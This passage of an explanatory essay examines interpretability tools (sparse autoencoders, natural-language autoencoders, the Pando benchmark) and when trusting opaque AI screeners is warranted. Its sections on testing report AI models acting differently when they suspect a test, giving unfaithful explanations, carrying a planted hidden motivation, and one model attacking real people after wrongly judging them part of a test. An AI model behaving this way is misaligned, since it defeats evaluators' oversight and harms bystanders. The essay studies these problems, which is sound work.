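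An autoencoder can rebuild the activations accurately without finding the features the network uses. In the example with two neurons, growth and a prior startup together produce (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with a separate direction for each fact can rebuild this exactly by giving both a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. One with a single direction for "growing company with an experienced founder" can rebuild it just as well with a penalty of only λ. If the two facts often occur together, training may therefore produce the combined feature, even though the network represents them separately.

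Real autoencoders have related problems. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. The usual summary scores are also often too crude to show whether an autoencoder has found anything the network learned, rather than structure that would exist with random weights. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a rap verse about the field, reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench.

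To explain a decision, researchers need more than a list of features. They can build an attribution graph, which traces how features led to a particular output. They replace some of the model's layers with a substitute made of sparse features, run the modified model on a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature added to later features and to the answer, before discarding the weak connections. For a startup application, the graph might run from the words "revenue doubled" through a feature for growth to the answer "yes".

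Anthropic used attribution graphs to find the two parallel paths by which one of its models adds 36 and 59. These graphs are built from a substitute for the model, which may compute things differently from the original, so researchers have to check each graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so an investor would need to compare many of them to learn what a screener does in general.

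### Turning activations into text

Someone has to interpret the output of all these tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method, released in May, whose output is ordinary text. It uses three copies of a language model:

1. The first copy is the model under study, which stays fixed and supplies the activations.
2. The second copy takes an activation, here meaning the list of numbers for one position in a text, and writes a description of it.
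3. The third copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstruction improved. For one couplet, the descriptions included the rhyme "rabbit" before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it.

The method has found things that the models left out of their writing. In one safety test, which gave Claude opportunities to take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the descriptions suggested that the model had recognized the situation as a test, although the model never wrote this in its reasoning. On a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In ordinary conversations, it was less than 1%, so the method probably doesn't produce such descriptions regardless of context.

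Anthropic also tried the method in an auditing game, in which auditors had to identify a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motivation led to dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors without access to the training data that had planted it won 12% to 15% of the time with the new method. Without the method, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but auditors using the method still failed at least 85% of the time, and a screener that slightly favoured certain names would give them far fewer clues than this model did.

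The third copy can reconstruct an activation accurately from a false description. Suppose the second copy wrote "the applicant plays chess" whenever the activation represented growth, and the third copy learned to turn that sentence back into the activation for growth. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. This exact error is unlikely, because both copies start out using words in their ordinary senses, but the reward does not penalize it.

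False details are a more common problem. If the third copy learns to ignore a detail, training does not penalize the second for including it. One description wrongly stated that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but a mistake about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also requires a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it describes.

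### Pando: recovering a planted screening rule

In most audits, nobody knows the model's actual decision rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting decision rules in language models. They then tested how well investigators could predict the models' decisions with and without tools for inspecting the models' internals. Their benchmark is similar to the startup screener problem.

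The model is given ten named facts about each case and answers yes or no. The cases involve buying a car, choosing a film or deciding whether to violate a safety policy. For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree, a series of questions in which the next question can depend on the last answer. The tree used one to four of the ten facts and gave a yes in 40% to 60% of cases. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 100,000 examples and kept it only if its answers matched the tree's more than 95% of the time.

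They also controlled whether a model could explain itself:

- *No explanation.* The model learned only to give decisions.
- *Faithful explanation.* It also learned to give the true reasons, such as "because oversight is low and risk is above 70".
- *Unfaithful explanation.* It learned to give reasons from a different tree, which shared no facts with the real one.

There were 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, tree size and type of explanation. The investigator was a pair of language models. For each model under study, GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the model's decisions.

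| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

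Asking the model to explain itself worked better than any internal tool if the model had learned to do so truthfully, but slightly worse than having only the ten decisions if it had learned to give false reasons. An investor usually cannot tell which kind of model they have.

Two tools helped under all three conditions: gradients, calculated here for each of the ten facts, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into likely next words, made almost no difference. With circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs, the investigator did 1.7 points worse than with no tool when the models had no training in explanation, and 2.3 points worse when their explanations were faithful. These averages have a margin of error of about two points either way, so the small differences mean little.

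The tools were better at showing which facts mattered than at recovering the full rule. Zhong and colleagues measured this with

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the facts named by the investigator that belong to the rule, and R is the share of the facts in the rule that the investigator named. Among models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%, while accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. An investigator can know that horsepower matters and still put the threshold in the wrong place.

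Accuracy fell sharply as rules used more facts. For rules based on two facts, relevance patching reached 90.4%, compared with 83.9% for the ten decisions alone. With three facts, as in the toy screener, the figures were 70.9% and 64.5%. With four, they were 60.8% and 57.2%, not much better than guessing.

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues then analysed the importance scores each tool gave to five facts in the car scenario. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for an additional 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2.3% of the variation in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. It could show that the model had represented a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

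An AI coding agent then spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 variants of the investigator. The best version scored one or two points higher than relevance patching, and most of that difference was within the margin of error.

A program that never looked inside the models nearly matched relevance patching on models with unfaithful explanations. It took a vote among possible decision trees that fitted the ten decisions, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% under the three conditions. Knowing that the rule was a tree therefore helped nearly as much as access to the network's internals, but an investor would not know the form of a real screener's rule.

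The paper also puts a ceiling on what any internal tool can add. If accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, the best possible improvement is at most

√(I / 2)

where I is the amount of information that the tool's output gives about new decisions, beyond what the investigator already has from the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 (in units based on natural logarithms). If the earlier decisions and a faithful explanation already reveal the rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

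These results depend heavily on the limit of ten random cases. With three cases, relevance patching led by about ten points on models whose explanations were missing or false, and with more than ten, the gaps narrowed. An investor that runs its own screener can test thousands of applications and choose them carefully, for example by changing one fact at a time, so *Pando* is most relevant to audits that can run only a few tests. Zhong and colleagues list chosen queries as a next step. *Pando*'s models are also small and its facts neatly labelled, so reading a rule from a large model that screens written applications would probably be harder.

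### When several mechanisms fit the evidence

*Pando*'s investigators could check their answers because the researchers had planted the rules. Without a known answer, two accounts of a network's internals may fit the same experiments equally well, which is called the problem of identifiability.

A small change to the toy screener shows how it can arise. If h1, which has a weight of 2, is replaced with two identical nodes that each have a weight of 1, all eight scores stay the same. A growing company with long answers still scores 2. Ablating either copy lowers that score only to 1, which is enough for an interview, but ablating both leads to a rejection. A researcher who tested one node at a time could therefore conclude that neither copy matters to the decision.

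Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state the assumptions that rule out such alternatives. Researchers who use patching, for instance, assume that the change does not activate a pathway that normally plays no part. Makelov and colleagues found a case where patching the direction that seemed right had the expected effect, but so did activating a different direction at right angles to it, so the experiment alone could not show which one the network normally used.

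None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined closely had a section on these assumptions. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and another three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, so the counts don't measure how common the practice is. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification," holds regardless of the counts, because rival descriptions can pass the same test.

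The tests used to judge circuits can rank the wrong one higher. To score a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network and measure how closely the output matches the original. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

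The result depends heavily on what replaces the missing signals. One task was to complete a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first. The researchers edited a known circuit to make pairs of circuits for comparison. The worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better score was on average about 25 percentage points less accurate than the other.

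Geng and colleagues blame the circuit's altered surroundings, which give its remaining parts inputs they would not normally get. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices. They had selected these cases, so the result shows that the cause is real but not how often it leads to errors. Some disagreement between the score and the test on new prompts was also to be expected, because the score compares the probabilities of all possible answers, while the test compares only the top answer.

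### The dispute over whether neurons are already readable

Because of superposition, much of the field had come to believe that researchers must untangle a network before they can study it. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in an essay on 15 October 2026. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people across the industry praised the essay, including Sam Altman, who had once been unable to say what his firm's screener looked for.

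In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines InceptionV1, an old image network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. He retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He concludes that faulty design caused the confusing neurons. He also rejects a famous example in which a network appeared to store a feature for cars among neurons for dogs, because he found nothing later in the network that used the combination.

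Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He argues that an apparent mixture of jobs is often a single job that has grown. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

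He calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. That dependence is a serious weakness, because a generous reader can find a common theme in almost any list of examples. The history of "iy" helps because it gives a reason for the grouping that does not depend on the reader's imagination.

Several researchers objected, in comments that *MIT Technology Review* gathered and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the addition network and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata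 has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Describing what a neuron detects is much easier than explaining how the network uses it, so the 90% and the 0.01% are less contradictory than they look. In the toy screener, h2 detects experienced founders with short answers. If h2's weight in the score were 0.9 instead of 1, that description would still be correct, but none of those founders would get an interview.

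In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence from a Qwen model that sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, called experts (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in the selected experts raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. These predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to tell apart from a neuron's usual subject. In a harder test, replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

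*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responded to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so even a simple fact usually cannot be read from a single neuron.

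The number of neurons involved may be the larger obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), researchers using the pseudonym inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, as Tigges and colleagues' result might suggest. But the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at one per second would take a person more than three days. AI agents can read them much faster, but someone would still have to turn the result into a rule that people can understand.

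In a survey published the same month, Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a model completely, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which tries to solve particular safety problems. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious failures, such as deception by a model. The dispute over neurons mainly concerns the ambitious aim. Shone and Dunlap (2026) had some success with the pragmatic aim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

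An investor could use neurons in the same limited way to check whether a screener responds to founders' names. The investor's engineers could look for neurons that respond to names, suppress them, and see whether the scores change. If they do, the engineers would know roughly where to look next, and could confirm the effect by swapping names on real applications. If the scores don't change, names might still influence them, because other neurons might carry the same information.

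## Whether trust requires knowing the rule

An investor will probably not know a screener's full rule, even if the investor's engineers have inspected its neurons, but still has to decide whether to use it. That decision depends on what the investor is trusting the screener to do and what evidence there is that it will.

### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, say that a person trusts a model to do something if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't. They call what the person expects of the model a *contract*, which can be as narrow as not discriminating by race. A model is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is *warranted* if it results from the model's trustworthiness, so that making the model worse at keeping the contract would, at least in theory, reduce the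 trust.

Suppose two partners at an investment firm both trust a screener to find growing companies. One has compared its past scores with the companies' later revenue, and the other is impressed by its polished display. If an engineer secretly broke the screener, the first partner would lose confidence at the next comparison, while the second would notice nothing. Only the first partner's trust is warranted, although the second can also rely on the screener while it works. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

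A system can meet one contract and break another. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a weapon that reliably hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. An army fighting another army might trust it, while a peacekeeping force would have good reason not to. A screener could predict revenue well and still mark down founders with foreign names, so a single rating of its trustworthiness would be misleading.

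Even overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a system should be trusted. Suppose a screener judges 80% of experienced founders correctly but only 20% of first-time founders, and the two groups are equally large. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. But an investor who knew this could use the screener for experienced founders and ignore it for the others. Jacovi and colleagues conclude from a similar case that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell when it is likely to be right.

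### The argument from opacity

The case against trusting a system whose rule is unknown has three premises:

1. Nobody can state the system's decision rule.
2. Without the rule, nobody can predict well enough how the system will behave in new cases.
3. Relying on a system is warranted only if people can predict its behaviour in new cases well enough.

If all three are true, relying on the system is unwarranted.

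The first premise is true of large networks if it refers to the whole rule, but many contracts concern only a small part of it. For example, we can know that the toy screener cannot respond to a founder's name without working out its rule, because the name is not one of its three inputs. It could still respond to a proxy for the name, such as answer length. If a language model reads the whole application, engineers can't rule out the name's influence so easily, although they can test for it.

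*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* defends something close to the second premise. It argues that opaque systems are harder to predict, and that ruling out particular kinds of behaviour may be impossible. If users of an object-recognition system do not know what causes its mistakes, they do not know in which situations to avoid using it.

### Predicting from a track record

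Doctors have relied on many treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone could explain its effect, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Having an explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because their theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

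Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply similar reasoning to medical AI. On their view, called computational reliabilism, doctors are justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four signs of a reliable process from earlier work on computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
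- *Robustness analysis.* They check whether a result reflects something real or is a side effect of how they built the model.
- *A history of use.* They look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge whether the results make sense.

None of these requires anyone to state the system's rule. Durán and Jongsma also argue that if people use a second program to explain the first, they then need a reason to trust the second. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a readable model, which needs no second program. Their main claim is that reliability does not require transparency, but they weaken it by calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

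#### The Swedish mammography trial

A neural network can be tested on a large scale without an explanation of its decisions, as a trial of breast cancer screening shows. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a neural network scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

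The trial followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
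| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The share of cancers found at screening is the number found there divided by all cancers in the group, for example 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. The difference from the control group is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 includes 1, or no difference. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

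Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers that screening caught early, and others may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

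No one had to state the network's rule to run this trial or use its results, so the second premise is false as a general claim. The trial supports a fairly narrow contract, that radiologists who use this system in this way will find at least as many cancers as two radiologists without it and raise no more false alarms. According to ecancer, the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the system works equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

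Mammography is also a favourable case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where a system points to something a doctor can examine. An investor has no such direct way to check a startup application's score.

### When a good record does not carry over

Someone who trusts a system because of its test results is trusting the test. According to Jacovi and colleagues, this assumes that the test cases represent those the system will be used on, that the world will not change much in the meantime, and that a good score means the system can keep the contract. The first two assumptions fail under distribution shift, when the cases a system is used on differ from those it was tested on.

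A tester who tried the toy screener only on applicants who gave short answers would find that growth never made a difference, because the screener judges those applicants by the founder's history alone. The tester's predictions would be perfect until someone submitted a long answer, whereas a person who knew the rule would predict both kinds of case correctly.

#### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released a model to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. According to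 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results from outside studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a proprietary form of logistic regression. It is therefore not a neural network, and people can read it if they have the weights. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning based on them may come too late to be useful. Anyone who could see the weights might have spotted this problem, but they would still have needed local data to measure how well the model worked in a particular hospital.

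Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many decision trees and adjusted to each site's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It did better than the original at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert. No single threshold suited all four systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare one of 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's.

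At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

#### A new version of the same system

Test results can also go out of date when the developer updates the system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model on past examinations. Version 1.7 gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

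The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of what was apparently the same product, and the highest score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read. A hospital that installed the newer version would therefore be using a somewhat different procedure. It would probably work at least as well, but the trial did not test it.

The second premise is therefore partly right. Testing can replace knowledge of the rule for cases like those tested, but that knowledge is most valuable for cases unlike them. A hospital with an opaque system has to test it again whenever the patient population or the system changes.

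#### Models that recognise a test

Repeated testing is less informative if a system recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Monitoring the system in use, typically by having another model review its actions and written reasoning, can partly make up for this. But monitoring may be getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that these tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

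A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that inspect the model's internals. In 43% of the transcripts, these tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for better or worse.

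A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made hardly any difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

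A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

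A small network that receives only three numbers about an applicant cannot detect a test from them. A language model that reads whole applications might, especially if they are obviously invented. An investor can make detection less likely by testing the model on copies of real applications, with only one fact changed and the same format and instructions as in normal use. Realistic tests are easier to run on a model that screens applications than on one that operates computers, because testing the latter realistically could cause real damage.

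### How much has to be predictable

The third premise is that people must be able to predict a system's behaviour "well enough". Sometimes predicting the rate of an outcome is enough. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down, but it can set its prices if it knows roughly how many will. Likewise, a screening programme can rely on the Swedish results without predicting which cancers the radiologists and the network will miss.

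How accurate the prediction must be also depends on what happens after a mistake. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* describes a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard checks the video first, the mistake does little harm, but if the system controls a weapon, someone may die. An investor can tolerate more unpredictability in a screener that decides which applications people read first than in one that rejects applications unread.

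Knowing that a prediction is reliable does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief without justifying any particular treatment.

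The third premise is plausible if "well enough" takes account of these differences. But then the argument rules out opaque systems only for purposes where nobody has tested them, or where mistakes that testing missed could do too much harm.

### The same standard for people

An investor who is good at picking founders may be unable to say how she does it, and firms rely on such people all the time. If opacity alone made reliance unwarranted, firms would have to stop. Durán and Jongsma agree with this objection, which they attribute to Zerilli and colleagues (2019). They reject the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. They add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they do not fully understand.

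One reply is that a model repeats its mistake for every applicant. Suppose a good founder applies to three investors, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the application. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If all three use the same model, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%. The true difference is smaller because investors share many prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. But Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms were rejected from every position more often than would happen by chance.

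Another reply is that people can be questioned and punished. Questioning is less useful than it seems, because people often give reasons that are not their real ones, as the shoppers did when they praised identical stockings. Punishment gives people a motive to be careful, but nobody can punish a network. A court or an employer can still punish whoever chose to use it, and engineers can retrain it, but this works only if someone is clearly responsible for the system.

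*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* offers a third reply, that people notice morally important details that no rulebook lists. A person reading applications might see that a founder's revenue fell because of an illness, and make allowances. The paper argues that machines lack this ability because, if anyone could write it down as rules, developers would probably have built it in. But this argument is weak for neural networks, which learn many things that nobody wrote down. An investor can test whether a given model makes such allowances.

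In some respects a model is easier to assess than a person, because an investor can rerun it on altered applications. The fair approach is to compare a system with whatever it would replace and to demand good evidence for both. The Swedish trial did this by comparing radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. A widely used model can repeat one mistake everywhere, which is a reason to ask for more evidence about it than about one radiologist.

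### Whether explanations improve people's trust

People can feel confident in a system for reasons unrelated to how well it works. To measure how much of their trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues suggest that researchers measure people's trust in a model, secretly make the model better or worse, and then measure their trust again. A larger change in trust would mean that more of it was warranted.

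Y Combinator could test its staff's trust in Paxel, its tool for scoring programmers' work with AI assistants. It could replace some of the scores on old applications with random numbers and ask staff to review those applications. If the reviewers relied on the random scores as heavily as on the real ones, their trust would not depend on what Paxel had measured.

Explanations are supposed to help people see when a model is wrong, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Jacovi and colleagues cite one experiment in which even data scientists with some understanding of the mathematics developed unwarranted trust in models. They also cite a case where a tool's interface could increase doctors' confidence in the tool without making the doctors significantly more accurate.

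In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its weights were less able to notice and correct it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

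Explanations may still help in some cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. A doctor who sees that a network has marked a blood vessel as a tumour can use medical knowledge to overrule it. Pricing apartments and reading medical images are also different tasks, and a kind of explanation that helps with one may be useless for the other.

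According to Jacovi and colleagues, understanding how a model reasons warrants someone's trust only if they also have a sound idea of how it should reason. A small decision tree for a highly technical task might be easy to read, but it would not help someone who knew nothing about the subject. Investors have some ideas about how a screener should reason, such as that the number of commas in an application should not matter. But they disagree about much else, and they could learn that a screener prefers experienced founders without knowing whether it should.

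### What would warrant relying on a startup screener

The most direct evidence that a screener works would be that the companies it favours do better than those it would reject. This evidence takes years to collect, and investors usually see outcomes only for companies they fund. Y Combinator could address the second problem by funding some low-scoring companies at random and comparing them with high-scoring ones.

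Suppose 10% of high-scoring companies succeed and 5% of low-scoring ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the firm would need about 435 companies in each group. At $500,000 each, funding the low-scoring group alone would cost about $218 million. The two groups together would have more than four times as many companies as the firm's winter 2026 group.

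A cheaper option is to have the screener score every applicant, hide the scores from the people who make the decisions, and compare the scores with how the funded companies are doing several years later. The scores need to be hidden because partners who saw them might give more help to companies with high scores. But this test would provide little evidence about the kinds of applicant Y Combinator rarely funds, and the market for startups might have changed by the time the results arrived. For example, a screener that did well on applications from 2016 could hardly have learned what to look for in a company built with AI coding agents.

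Narrower contracts are much quicker to test. To check whether founders' names affect decisions, the firm could take 3,000 real applications and run each one twice, under two different names. If the name changes the decision in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no changes at all is

(1 − p)^3000

For p = 0.001, this is about 5%. If no decision changed, the firm could be 95% confident that these name changes affect fewer than one decision in a thousand on applications of that kind. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the firm would also have to run identical copies of an application and measure how often the decisions differ.

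The firm could also check how many promising applications the screener rejects. Suppose it rejects 20,000, and experienced staff read a random 500 of them without knowing the screener's decision. If they would have interviewed 10 of those founders, or 2%, the screener has probably rejected about 400 founders the staff would have interviewed. Allowing for chance, the true number could be from about 200 to 700. This measures only agreement with the staff, whose judgement may be poor.

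Good results on these two tests would justify using the screener to decide which applications people read first, as long as people still read the rest. But the tests would not show that it can pick successful companies, and without evidence that it can, the firm would have little justification for letting it reject applicants on its own. After each retraining, the firm could repeat both tests within weeks, but it would have to wait years for new evidence of how the companies fared.

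## Reasons owed to the people being judged

A screener could pass both of those tests and still reject hundreds of founders whom experienced staff would have interviewed. Its good record may justify the firm in using it, but none of those founders can learn from that record why the screener rejected them.

### What a rejected person can do with a reason

A rejected founder might want a reason so that she can contest a mistake, decide what to change before applying again, or check that the decision was not based on unlawful grounds. Each purpose requires different information.

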